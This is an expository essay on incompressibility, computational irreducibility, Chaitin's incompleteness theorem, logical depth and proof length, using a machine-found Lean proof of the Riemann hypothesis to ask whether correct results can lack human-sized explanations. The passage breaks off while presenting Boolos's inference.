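# Incompressible truths and computational irreducibility as limits on explanation

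## What it would mean for a correct result to have no short explanation

In the theory of computation, an object is incompressible when the shortest program that prints it is about as long as the object itself. A process is computationally irreducible when nobody can find its outcome with substantially less work than running it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently founded the mathematics of incompressibility in the 1960s, and the physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced the term computational irreducibility in the 1980s. Both ideas bear on whether a correct result can lack any explanation much shorter than the computation that produced it. This question now matters in practice because machines produce important results that people can confirm but cannot follow.

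On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the prime numbers. In the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's plain version, the number of primes up to n is what you would expect if each whole number x had an independent 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, with an error not much larger than the square root of n. Alpöge published no paper with the proof, only about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the statement and proof are correct, and said they looked forward to work explaining the new ideas. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, offers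 a 265-page guide that reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements, none of which it proves outright. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a short derivation but leaves out one arithmetic bound it needs. So the theorem is known to be true, but neither account yet explains why from start to finish.

A short explanation of a correct result may exist but not have been found yet, or there may be none. To ask which is true, we first need to define what it would mean for none to exist, using a few ideas from logic and computer science.

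### Programs, proofs and checkers

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can carry out without judgement. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives a one-line example: for i from 1 to 10,000, print 1. This instruction is about thirty characters long and prints ten thousand characters.

A universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory, because it can imitate every other computer. An ordinary laptop would be one if its memory never ran out. Some systems that don't look like computers are also universal. In *Complexity in the Universe*, the physicist Charles Bennett gives the example of a single particle moving in a suitably shaped box. He notes that one could choose a starting condition from which the particle enters a marked region if and only if White has a winning strategy in chess. Results about programs therefore apply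 to many things besides electronics.

Some programs never stop. Suppose a program checks the even numbers from 4 upward and stops at the first one that is not a sum of two primes. It stops exactly if Goldbach's conjecture, that no such number exists, is false. If the program does stop, running it will eventually show this, but running it can never show that it won't stop. The halting problem is the task of telling, for any program, whether it stops. Alan Turing's 1936 work shows that no program can do this. If a program H could, someone could write a program D that reads the text of any program p and uses H to find out whether p stops when it receives its own text as input. D then runs forever if p stops, and stops if p runs forever. When D receives its own text, it stops exactly if it does not stop. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. The argument rules out a single method that works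 for every program, but we can still determine whether many individual programs stop.

A formal theory is a fixed set of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check. In a small theory of addition, S(x) means the number after x, and the two axioms are x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y). To prove that 1 + 1 = 2, we write 1 as S(0). The second axiom turns S(0) + S(0) into S(S(0) + 0), and the first turns that into S(S(0)), which is 2. A formal proof makes every inference explicit. Each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, so a computer can check it by comparing symbols, without understanding the proof. Mathematicians mostly write less formal proofs, which De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, describe as arguments in natural language, full of gaps and tacit assumptions, that experts check by understanding them.

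Nobody would want to check millions of such lines by eye, but a proof assistant, a program, can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. Lean is the best known. Its standing among mathematicians grew in 2021, when the prominent mathematician Peter Scholze asked its users to validate and clarify a complicated new proof of his, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) recounts.

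After Lean accepts a proof, people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the theorem, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that the checker itself is sound. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls that bugs in Lean's core have let through proofs that 0 = 1. For the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities therefore relied on several checkers that different people had written in different programming languages. Two of these have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof. This is about as much assurance as mathematics has ever had that a long argument is correct, but a person could carry out every one of these checks without learning anything about why the theorem holds.

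### Four claims that come apart

Someone who says that a result "has no short explanation" may mean any of four things:

- *No short description.* Every program that prints the object is about as long as the object.
- *No proof, or no short one.* The statement is true, but a given formal theory contains no proof of it, or only enormous ones.
- *No faster prediction.* No method gives the outcome of a process with substantially less work than running the process.
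- *No human-sized explanation.* Nothing that a trained person could read and grasp in the time available for the decision or study at hand would explain the result.

Each line is about something different. We describe objects, prove statements within a theory, and predict processes. Whether an explanation is human-sized depends on who is reading and how long they have. Examples show that we can infer little from one claim about the others.

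The first billion decimal digits of pi look patternless, yet a short program prints them. Making the program stop in the right place requires adding only the number one billion, which takes thirty binary digits to write. Computing the digits takes roughly 10 to 30 seconds on recent laptops and desktops, according to the timings Yee lists for his pi-computing program in *y-cruncher*, and the record of 314 trillion digits took 110 days on a server with 384 processor cores. Pi thus has a short description, but producing its digits from that description takes a good deal of work. This does not show that the work is unavoidable. Bennett observes that no known program for producing the second million digits of pi is both small and fast, but adds that nobody has proved that no such program exists.

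A record of a billion tosses of a fair coin, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, fills 125 megabytes. Grünwald and Vitányi derive a bound by which the chance that any program more than twenty bits shorter than the record would print it is less than one in a million. The length of the shortest program that prints the record is its Kolmogorov complexity. The record has no short description, but there is also nothing to compute, because the best program more or less contains the record and copies it out. Wiles, in *Kolmogorov Complexity vs. Computational Irreducibility*, makes the same distinction between a limit on how briefly one can describe an object and a limit on how quickly one can predict a process.

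Even the coin record can be partly explained. The number of heads will almost certainly lie within 100,000 of 500 million, and the fairness of the coin explains that completely. The head count is a coarse-graining of the record, a simpler description that keeps only some of its features. The exact sequence, however, has no short explanation. Whether something is inexplicable therefore depends on which of its features someone wants explained.

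A process may also have no shortcut for predicting its outcome. A counter that starts at 0 and adds 3 at every step does have one, because after n steps it shows 3n. Wolfram conjectured that most systems have no such shortcut. His standard examples are cellular automata, grids of cells that all update together by one fixed rule. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) defines such an automaton as irreducible if the only way to know its state after n steps is to run it for n steps. If an irreducible automaton starts from a simple pattern, its state after n steps still has a short description, consisting of the rule, the starting pattern and n. A person can fully understand the rule and check any single step by hand, but still has to run all n steps to learn the outcome.

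*Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) adds two cautions. First, the usual theory of running times compares inputs of growing length, so it does not apply to one machine with one fixed input, even though that computation may still have a shortcut. Second, failing to find a shortcut, even after a long search, does not show that none exists.

The same caution applies to proofs. For any given theory, some true statements have no proof in it. If a sound theory proved every true statement of the form "this program never stops", a machine could solve the halting problem, which is unsolvable, by running a program and searching through the theory's proofs at the same time. But a long proof is not evidence that no short one exists. Five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a Lean proof of the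 same theorems in about 76,000 lines.

A result with a long proof can still have an easy explanation. If two opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, 31 dominoes cannot cover the remaining 62 squares. A program could prove this by trying every arrangement and recording that each one fails. A person can explain it more simply. Every domino covers one black and one white square, but the two missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

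Chess endgames are an awkward case. For positions with only a few pieces left, computers have worked out the result of every line of play and stored it in tables called tablebases. A tablebase can show with certainty that one move wins and every other move draws or loses, but it contains no reasons. The whole table has a short description, because a short program can contain the rules of chess and a search procedure. The exhaustive search amounts to a proof, and anyone with the table can look up the move at once. The only thing missing is an explanation that a strong player could understand and use, and one may exist even if nobody has stated it.

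### What counts as human-sized

The length of explanation a person can use depends on how much time they have. Rubinstein's 265 pages might suit a number theorist with a free term, but they are useless to an official who must make a decision by the end of the afternoon. Reading 17 million lines of Lean at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days, with no time to think about any of them. Alpöge's unpublished prose version would hardly help. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives its length as about 60,000 pages, after Alpöge admitted that his earlier figure of 250,000 was a joke.

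Length in bits or pages is only a rough guide, because much depends on what the reader already knows. For programs this dependence is mild, because changing the programming language alters the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, roughly the size of a translator between the two languages. For people, the equivalent of that translator is an education, which can take far longer than reading the explanation itself. A one-page argument in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics may take five years of study to understand, and it seems fair to count those years as part of the effort of understanding it.

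Distillation here means turning a machine's result into an explanation small enough for a person to understand. (Engineers also use the word for training a small model on a large one's outputs.) Aaronson thinks mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can "explain and distill and reconstruct the ideas for themselves", and he guesses that this will take years. But Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine* thinks mathematicians would probably accept a verified proof before anyone understood it.

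De Toffoli and Duede regard that as a loss. They hold that a proof is valuable because it lets each mathematician believe the theorem for reasons that do not rest on anyone's testimony. Someone who reruns the Lean check no longer has to trust Alpöge, but does have to trust the people who wrote the checkers.

### Judging the work of more capable systems

Mathematics is a favourable case because a checker can confirm a result that nobody understands. An engineer reviewing a machine's bridge design has no such checker, and neither does a doctor considering a treatment that a machine recommends, so they ask for reasons. If every correct result had an explanation short enough for a person to follow, they could insist on seeing it before approving anything, and would lose only the time taken to find it. But if some correct results have no such explanation, insisting on one would mean rejecting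 good answers. The only alternative would be to approve on other grounds, such as the system's record on problems whose answers people later learned.

When a system gives a recommendation without an intelligible reason, a reviewer can't tell from the outside whether no such reason exists, the system failed to produce one, or the recommendation is wrong. It therefore matters which of the four claims someone relies on. A developer who cited theorems about random strings to excuse an opaque recommendation would be using a result about descriptions to support a claim about what people can understand.

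The four claims also need different kinds of evidence. Theorems bear most directly on description and proof, though we learn more from them about strings and statements in bulk than about any particular one. For instance, almost all long strings are incompressible, but Grünwald and Vitányi explain that no program can compute the length of the shortest description for every string it is given. The evidence on prediction includes theorems as well as experiments in which researchers run every program up to some small size and look for shortcuts.

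Whether human-sized explanations exist is largely an empirical question, and the evidence is more varied. Philosophical work on explanation helps to settle what would count as one. Solved games provide many correct answers without reasons, and machine-made proofs show how far and how quickly experts can shorten an argument. Teaching experiments measure whether people can do something afterwards that they could not do before. Research on neural networks tests whether a simple account of how a system works still predicts what it does. A success in any of these areas settles the case at hand, but a failure is harder to interpret because there may be an explanation that nobody has found yet.

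## Kolmogorov complexity and why most strings are incompressible

Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints an object, grew out of three separate projects. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, wanted a rule for prediction and proposed giving higher prior probability to sequences that a universal computer can print from shorter inputs. Chaitin, in *On the Length of Programs for Computing Finite Binary Sequences*, asked which binary sequences need the longest programs and suggested calling them patternless. Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, translated from his 1965 Russian paper, wanted to measure the information in a single object. He wrote that probability theory works well for a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but that applying it to *War and Peace* would require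 placing the novel in a set of "possible novels" and giving each a probability.

The theory deals with strings of zeros and ones, because such strings can encode any finite object. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer print x and stop. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short loop prints it. K(x) is never much greater than the length of x, because a program can always contain the whole string and an instruction to print it.

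### What the choice of computer hides

K(x) depends on U, since a string that a short program can print in one programming language may need a longer program in another. By the invariance theorem, for any two suitable computers U and V there is a constant c such that K(x) on U and K(x) on V differ by at most c for every string x. A program for V can run on U if a description of V is put in front of it, and that description has the same length whatever the program prints. Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems*, calls this length the cost of simulating V. The theorem does not hold for all universal machines. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, gives the example of a universal machine that runs a program only if it is written out twice. This doubles every complexity, so no constant bounds the difference.

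Kolmogorov expected a string's complexity to differ by hundreds of bits, rather than tens of thousands, between reasonable choices of computer. That difference hardly matters for a text as long as *War and Peace*, but it makes the complexity of a short string such as 0110 meaningless, because anyone can design a language in which a one-bit program prints it. Vitányi makes the same objection to experiments that estimate the complexity of very short strings from the output of small machines. The estimates are mostly below 20 bits, but they rely on a theorem whose constant he puts at far more than 100.

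The constant is also about as large as a short explanation. Kolmogorov's department in Moscow had people guess how literary texts continue, and the results implied that such prose carries at most about 0.9 to 1.4 bits of information per character. At that rate, 300 bits is two or three sentences, about enough to explain why dominoes cannot cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. We therefore can't use Kolmogorov complexity to decide which of two short arguments is simpler, although we can use it to distinguish a page from a library.

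### Too few short programs

Simple counting proves that most strings are incompressible. There is one program of length zero (the empty one), two of length one, four of length two, and so on, which makes 2^m − 1 programs shorter than m bits. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than 2^(n−k) of the 2^n strings of length n have a program shorter than n − k bits. That is less than 1 in 2^k of them.

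There are 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits but only 1,023 programs shorter than 10 bits, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can be compressed by more than 10 bits. The same limit holds for strings of a million bits. Fewer than one string in a million can be compressed by more than 20 bits, and the chance that a random 1,000-bit string has a program less than half its length is below 1 in 2^500. At every length, at least one string has no program shorter than itself, because there are 2^n strings of n bits and only 2^n − 1 programs shorter than n bits.

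The argument holds for any programming language, for English sentences, and for any other notation in which each description picks out at most one object. No intelligence, however great, can find short descriptions for most strings, because there aren't enough short descriptions.

### Why no program can compute it

Knowing that nearly all strings are incompressible doesn't tell us whether a particular string is. The obstacle resembles a puzzle that Bertrand Russell credited to G. G. Berry, a librarian at Oxford. The phrase "the smallest positive integer that nobody can define in fewer than twenty English words" seems to define that integer in fourteen words. In English one can blame the vagueness of "define", but a program printing a string has a precise meaning.

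Suppose a program a million bits long could compute K(x) for every x. We could build it into a larger program that goes through all strings in order of length, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first whose complexity exceeds one billion. Such a string exists because only finitely many programs have a billion bits or fewer. The larger program consists of the original million bits, thirty bits for the number one billion, and a short loop. So a program of little more than a million bits prints a string that no program of up to a billion bits can print, which is a contradiction. Making the original program longer would not avoid this, because we could raise the target, and doubling the target adds only one bit to the larger program.

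Vitányi proves the stronger result that no program can give correct answers for infinitely many strings without also giving some wrong ones, even if it is allowed to give no answer for most strings.

We cannot compute K(x) simply by running every program shorter than x and seeing which ones print it, because some of those programs never stop and the halting problem prevents us from reliably identifying them. We can instead run them all for t steps and record the length of the shortest that has printed x so far. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) explains that this estimate never increases as t grows and equals K(x) after some finite time. In general, we cannot tell when the estimate has reached K(x).

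A short program proves that a string is compressible, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the string is incompressible. Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Computational Complexity*, recalls a course at Columbia University in which students competed to write the shortest program for each exercise. Sometimes nobody could improve on the best entry, but the students knew that only a proof would show it was the shortest, and they never came close to finding one. He later showed that any given formal theory can prove lower bounds on program length only up to a fixed limit.

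File compressors have the same weakness. One that looks for repeated passages can shorten the digits of pi only by using the fact that every character is a digit. When Vitányi uses compressors to estimate the complexity of natural data, he has to assume that the data contain no regularities like pi's that the compressors would miss.

### Why this does not settle the question of explanation

The counting argument is about strings picked at random, so it doesn't show that most truths have no explanation. Scientists and mathematicians don't pick their subjects at random, and the results they care about come from laws, axioms or the rules of a game. If a program of 10,000 bits produces a result, the complexity of that result is at most about 10,000 bits, no matter how long the program runs or how much output it produces.

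There is also nothing to explain about a random string beyond the process that generated it. Chaitin remarks that a scientist with random observations can only show them to a colleague and say "it was this". This is a limit on explanation in a sense, but a scientist who reaches it hasn't missed any insight.

In mathematics incompressibility is even less of an obstacle. Chaitin describes a program that lists every theorem of a formal theory. It generates all texts in order of length, checks whether each is a valid proof, and prints what the valid ones prove. With a small change, it stops at the first proof of a chosen statement and prints that proof. The changed program contains little more than a proof checker, the axioms and the statement, so the proof's complexity is at most their combined length plus a constant. This bound applies to the shortest Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which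 may be much shorter than the proofs already found.

The program would be useless in practice because it would have too many texts to search. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 10^2000 texts of 1,000 characters, and Luke Sernau's Lean proof of the hypothesis, posted five days after Alpöge's, has about 76,000 lines. So nobody could ever recover the shortest proof from its short description. If some theorems have no human-sized explanation, the reason cannot be that their proofs are incompressible, at least while the measure ignores running time.

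### Separating structure from noise

Kolmogorov complexity counts every bit of a shortest program equally, whether the bit records a law of nature or the result of a coin toss. *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* points out that, almost certainly, every bit in a record of fair coin tosses is meaningless information.

A two-part code separates the two kinds of information. *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) gives the example of a loaded coin that lands on one side twice as often as the other. For a record of a million tosses, the first part of the code gives the number of heads and takes about 20 bits. The second part gives the record's position in a list of all records with that number of heads and takes about 918,000 bits. The whole code is about 82,000 bits shorter than the record, and with high probability no program that outputs the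 record is much shorter than the code.

In general, the first part of the code describes a finite set A that contains x, and the second part picks x out of A. The set is a model of x, and the code's length is K(A) plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of members of A. A model can be too loose, like the set of all million-bit strings, which takes very few bits to describe but leaves out the coin's bias. It can also be too tight. If x is the only member of A, the second part is empty, but the model includes every chance outcome of the tosses as if it were part of the law.

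Kolmogorov's structure function shows when to stop adding detail to a model. For each budget of k bits, it gives the logarithm of the size of the smallest set containing x that a program of at most k bits can describe. Kolmogorov presented it in talks in 1973 and 1974 but published only a brief abstract, so historians rely partly on a photograph of his blackboard in Tallinn. For the loaded coin, the function is 1,000,000 while the budget is too small to state the number of heads, and drops to about 918,000 once the budget is large enough. After that, each extra bit in the model saves only one bit in the second part, the index that picks x out of the set, so the extra bits only record noise.

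The *sophistication* of a string, a term Moshe Koppel introduced in 1988, is the size of the smallest model whose two-part code is within a few bits of the string's shortest program. A random string has almost no sophistication, since "all strings of this length" is already the right model, and a string of a million ones has very little. In one account that Semenov and colleagues quote, the model for the *Mona Lisa* would describe the painting down to the level of brush strokes and treat the strokes themselves as noise.

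*Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) recommends sophistication as the cleanest way to separate interesting from random information, though, like Kolmogorov complexity, it can't be computed. Highly sophisticated strings exist, but *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that nobody can prove that any particular string's sophistication exceeds a certain constant. Such a proof would also establish that the string has high Kolmogorov complexity, and Chaitin's theorem shows that this can't be proved.

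### Logical depth

Kolmogorov ended his 1965 paper by admitting that his measure of complexity doesn't account for how long a program takes to run. Some objects have very short programs, he wrote, but producing the objects from them requires computations "of a thoroughly unreal duration". In a later talk he gave the example of old books of mathematical tables, which often included rules for interpolation. These rules made the tables shorter but slower to use.

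Semenov and colleagues show how to turn his remark about unreal durations into a theorem. One example is the first million-bit string, in dictionary order, that no program shorter than a million bits prints within 10^100 steps. The counting argument guarantees that this string exists. A short program can find it by running all the shorter programs for 10^100 steps each and printing the first string they miss. But by construction, any program that prints it within 10^100 steps must be at least a million bits long. We can define the string and prove these things about it, but computing it would take too long for anyone ever to see it.

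Charles Bennett's measure of this property, *logical depth*, first appeared in print in a 1977 paper by Chaitin, and Bennett published his full treatment in 1988. The depth of x at significance level s is the least time in which any program at most s bits longer than the shortest one prints x. The s bits of slack make the measure more stable than the running time of the shortest program alone. Suppose the shortest program takes a century and another, three bits longer, takes a second. A change of programming language could easily reverse the three-bit advantage, and without the slack the depth would drop from a century to a second. Bennett's final definition also gives weight to all the programs that print x, since many slightly longer ones can matter as much as a single short one.

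The slack can be interpreted naturally using Solomonoff's probabilities, under which each extra bit halves the probability of a program. If a string is deep at a significance level of 100 bits, any quick way of producing it relies on a coincidence with a probability of less than one in 10^30. Bennett had both natural and mathematical objects in mind. He counted a gas and a perfect crystal as trivial, but thought the sequence of bases in a DNA molecule was most probably the product of an extremely long evolutionary process.

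The measures give different verdicts on a record of fair coin tosses, the digits of pi and an endgame table in chess:

| | A billion coin tosses | First billion digits of pi | Complete endgame table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | About a billion bits | At most a short program plus 30 bits | At most the rules plus a search program |
| Noise left by the best model | About a billion bits | None | None |
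| Sophistication | Near zero | No more than the short program | No more than the search program |
| Logical depth | Time to copy the record | Unproved; seconds on the fastest known programs | Unproved; at most the time of the search |

Only the last row could separate pi from the endgame table. Sophistication cannot, because anything that a real computer has printed from a near-shortest program must have low sophistication. This follows from *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013), which relates the two measures through the Busy Beaver function, the longest time that a program of a given size can run before stopping. That function outgrows every computable function, so a highly sophisticated string takes an enormous time to produce from a near-shortest program. Depth measured in ordinary steps still distinguishes a computation that takes a second from one that takes a century, which makes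 it the better measure for results that are short to state but take a long time to compute.

Proving that a familiar object is deep is much harder. In 1979 the computer scientist Leonard Adleman offered as an example the largest prime factor of 2^136 + 1, which takes a few words to specify and took a lot of work to find. A laptop now finds it almost at once. The factor also has only 21 digits, which is too short for the formal measures to be very informative. For longer objects, running times depend on the type of computer, and Semenov and colleagues note that attempts to prove lower bounds soon run into the unsolved P versus NP question, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The running time of the best known method therefore shows only how deep an object might be.

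Depth also requires a long object. If a huge search shows that a game is a draw, a program that simply prints "draw" gives the same answer immediately, so the string has no depth. The long computation is needed to justify the answer, for example with a complete table of positions or a proof. Bennett compared a shortest program to a scientific theory, whose plausibility depends on how little it assumes, not on how long it takes to deduce the observations from it. By that standard, the rules of the game already explain the draw, although a player who knows only the rules does not know why neither side can win.

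## What a formal theory cannot prove, or cannot prove briefly

Nearly all long strings are incompressible, but any formal theory can prove this for only finitely many of them. Chaitin discovered this limit in the early 1970s and concluded that some mathematical facts are true for no reason simpler than themselves. Other theorems, dating back to Kurt Gödel, concern statements that a theory can prove, but only at enormous length. These theorems matter more for machine-made results, because those results often come with proofs.

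### Chaitin's incompleteness theorem

A theory is sound if it proves only true statements. By Chaitin's theorem, every sound theory T that includes basic arithmetic has a bound L such that T cannot prove "K(w) > L" for any string w. The proof adapts the Berry argument that no program can compute K, replacing the computation of K with a search through T's proofs.

Suppose a program searches through T's proofs in order of length, stops at the first one that proves "K(w) > 20,000" for some particular string w, and prints w. Say the axioms, proof checker and search loop take 10,000 bits, and the number 20,000 takes another 15. If T proved any statement of this form, the program would find a proof and print the string w. Since T is sound, no program of 20,000 bits or fewer could print that string, but the search program has only 10,015 bits. This contradiction shows that T contains no such proof,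 so the search never ends.

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates the theorem with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, assuming that ZFC's bound is about 5,000 bits. Fewer than one in 2^999 strings of 6,000 bits have a program of at most 5,000 bits. Anyone who tosses a coin 6,000 times therefore almost certainly gets a string w for which "K(w) > 5,000" is true but unprovable in ZFC. ZFC can prove that nearly all strings of this length have such high complexity, because the counting argument is elementary, but it can't prove this of any particular string.

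*On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) shows that an algorithm can compute a suitable L from a theory's axioms, but that no algorithm can produce, for every such theory, a specific string whose complexity exceeds L. Enough coin flips will almost certainly produce one.

### The halting probability

Chaitin's other famous example is a single number. Feed a universal computer the results of coin tosses, one bit at a time, until it has a complete program, and then let the program run. The halting probability, Omega, is the chance that it eventually stops. The programs must be self-delimiting, which means that no complete program is the beginning of a longer one. A program p of |p| bits then comes up with probability 2^−|p|, and Omega is the sum of these probabilities over all programs that stop:

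Ω = Σ 2^−|p|

Omega's value depends on the programming language, but in any language its first N binary digits would settle the halting problem for every program of up to N bits. Suppose a toy computer has only three programs, 0, 10 and 110, and that 0 and 110 stop while 10 runs forever. Omega is then 1/2 + 1/8, or 0.101 in binary. Someone who knew only the first two digits, 0.10, could run all three programs side by side and add up the probabilities of those that had stopped. Once program 0 stops, the total is at least 0.10. If program 10 also stopped, it would add 1/4 and raise the total to at least 0.11, which contradicts the known digits, so program 10 must run forever.

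The method would take far too long on a real computer, but it works in principle, and it shows that nobody can compress Omega's digits by much. Given the first N digits, a program could find everything that programs of up to N bits print, and then print a string that isn't on the list. That string has complexity above N, so the digits must contain nearly N bits of information. According to Chaitin's *The Limits of Mathematics*, a program that prints the first N digits needs more than N − 8,000 bits.

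Reasoning from axioms does no better. If a theory proved what the first N digits of Omega are, a program could search through its proofs and print them. That program would be little longer than the axioms, so N bits of axioms can determine at most about N digits. Calude and Jürgensen, in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, show how to compute, for a given theory, a limit on how many digits of Omega it can determine, even if they are not consecutive.

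Chaitin regards a proof as the reason a mathematical statement is true, and holds that an explanation must be simpler than what it explains. He therefore describes Omega's digits in *The Halting Probability Omega* as "true for no reason (no reason simpler than they are)". He takes this to refute Leibniz's principle of sufficient reason, which holds that everything true is true for a reason. Beyond a certain point, a theory can prove more digits only if they are added as axioms. He suggests in *Epistemology as Information Theory* that this makes pure mathematics more like biology than physics.

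### Whether complexity is the cause

In *Gödel's Theorem and Information*, Chaitin (1982) argued more generally that nobody can derive a theorem from axioms that contain less information than it does, and that unprovable truths are therefore "natural and widespread". In his comparison, ten pounds of axioms can't yield a twenty-pound theorem. The logician Michiel van Lambalgen replied in 1989 that "Chaitin's mathematics does not support his philosophical conclusions" (quoted in Salehi, 2023, *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability*).

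Basic arithmetic provides a simple counterexample to the comparison with pounds. It proves n + 1 = 1 + n for every number n, and when n has a billion random digits, the theorem as a string of symbols is far more complex than the axioms. Chaitin's incompleteness theorem limits what a theory can prove about the complexity of particular objects, but not how complex its theorems can be. By 1992 Chaitin had restated his principle in this narrower form, which Salehi points out is just the incompleteness theorem.

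Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, traces the bound L to a single program. If we list all programs in order and measure complexity by position in the list, L is set by the first program that never stops even though the theory can't prove that it never stops. The theory can't rule out that this program will one day print w, so it can't prove that w needs a program further down the list. L therefore depends on how the programs are ordered. By reordering them, Raatikainen makes L zero for every sound theory from a very weak arithmetic up to ZFC, or makes it as large as he likes.

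He grants that these orderings are bizarre. The invariance theorem doesn't protect L from them. It limits how much a change of programming language can alter a string's complexity, but the limit is a constant that can be bigger than L.

Raatikainen's other examples work without a strange ordering. Second-order arithmetic is strong enough for all of ordinary mathematics, while Robinson arithmetic, which lacks the principle of induction, is extremely weak. Suppose the strong theory has the larger L. We can add to the weak theory, as axioms, the finitely many true statements "this program never stops" that the strong theory proves about programs below its bound. The two theories now have the same L. If we add one more such axiom, about the first program that never stops without the strong theory being able to prove it, the weak theory has the larger L, although it still "can prove hardly any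 mathematical results". The size of L is therefore no guide to how much mathematics a theory contains.

Torkel Franzén made related objections in a 2005 book on the misuse of Gödel's theorem. The unprovable facts are also very specialized, since all of them are either lower bounds on the complexity of particular strings or digits of a number that Chaitin defined for the purpose. The continuum hypothesis, one of the best-known statements that ZFC can neither prove nor disprove, is a short statement about the sizes of infinite sets.

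Raatikainen also rejects the phrase "true for no reason". In a mailing-list post, *interpretation of Chaitin's work*, he points out that many beautifully simple theorems follow only from axioms more complex than themselves. By Chaitin's definition these theorems would also be true for no reason, which Raatikainen calls preposterous. This is a good objection to using the phrase for a single fact, but it does not affect the result that Omega's digits, taken together, cannot be derived from a much smaller set of axioms.

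Calude and Jürgensen tried to rescue the general principle by measuring a sentence's complexity as the length of its shortest program minus the length of the sentence. On this measure n + 1 = 1 + n stays simple for every n, because the program and the sentence grow together. They argue that no theorem of a given theory exceeds a fixed value on this measure, and that the share of true sentences the theory can prove tends to zero as the sentences get longer.

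Salehi shows that the new measure fails too. For any sentence S, the sentence "if 0 = 1, then S" is provable, because a false premise implies anything. It is only a few symbols longer than S and about equally complex, so it scores about the same. If some sentences score too high to be provable, adding the premise turns them into theorems that score almost as high. This also undermines the claim about shares, because every sentence can be made into a slightly longer theorem. In an ordinary logical language, theorems therefore make up at least a fixed fraction of all sentences, however long the sentences are.

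None of this affects the Riemann hypothesis or any other result that a machine has already proved. The relevant limit for these results is how long a proof has to be.

### Short statements with long proofs

For any theory with basic arithmetic, no computable function of a theorem's length can limit how long its shortest proof is. Suppose some computable function f did, so that every theorem of n symbols had a proof of at most f(n) symbols. We could then find out whether a statement is a theorem by computing f(n) and checking every text up to that length. This would let us decide, for any program, whether the theory proves that it stops. A sound theory proves this of exactly the programs that do stop, because a complete record of the run serves as a proof. We would have solved the halting problem, which is impossible. So even if f(n) is 2^n or a stack of n 2s, some theorems have only longer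 proofs.

Gödel's method of self-reference gives an example. Let G be the sentence "no proof of G in T has fewer than 10^100 symbols". If T had a proof that short, G would be false and T would have proved a falsehood. So if T is sound, G is true and every proof of G in T has at least 10^100 symbols, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. G is provable in T, because a proof can list all the shorter texts and verify that none of them is a proof of G. The argument above shows in a few sentences that G is true, but it relies on the soundness of T, which T can't prove.

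Logicians have also measured this effect for a more natural statement, that a theory has no proof of a contradiction in n symbols or fewer. *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) reviews results by Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák, who showed that the theory's shortest proof of this statement has at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε above zero. If n is an exponential tower of ten 10s, the statement is still short because n has a short definition, but its shortest proof in the theory is unimaginably long.

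Gödel announced the general result in 1936. First-order arithmetic deals only with numbers, second-order arithmetic adds sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic adds sets of those sets, and so on. He stated that for any computable function g, infinitely many theorems have a proof of some length n at one level but no proof of length g(n) or less at the level below. Gödel measured length in steps, not symbols, and never published a proof. Others proved the version for symbols in 1952 and 1971. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gave the first publicly known proof for the case where length is counted in steps and arithmetic has the usual symbols for addition and multiplication.

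### Boolos's inference

In 1987 the philosopher George Boolos published an example that needs no self-reference. It has five premises:

- f(n, 1) = 2
- f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2
- f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))
- 1 has the property D
- if x has the property D, so does x + 1

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has the property D. The premises make f grow extremely fast. f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2^x, and f(3, x) is a tower of exponents made of x 2s. The tower for f(4, 4) has 65,536 2s.

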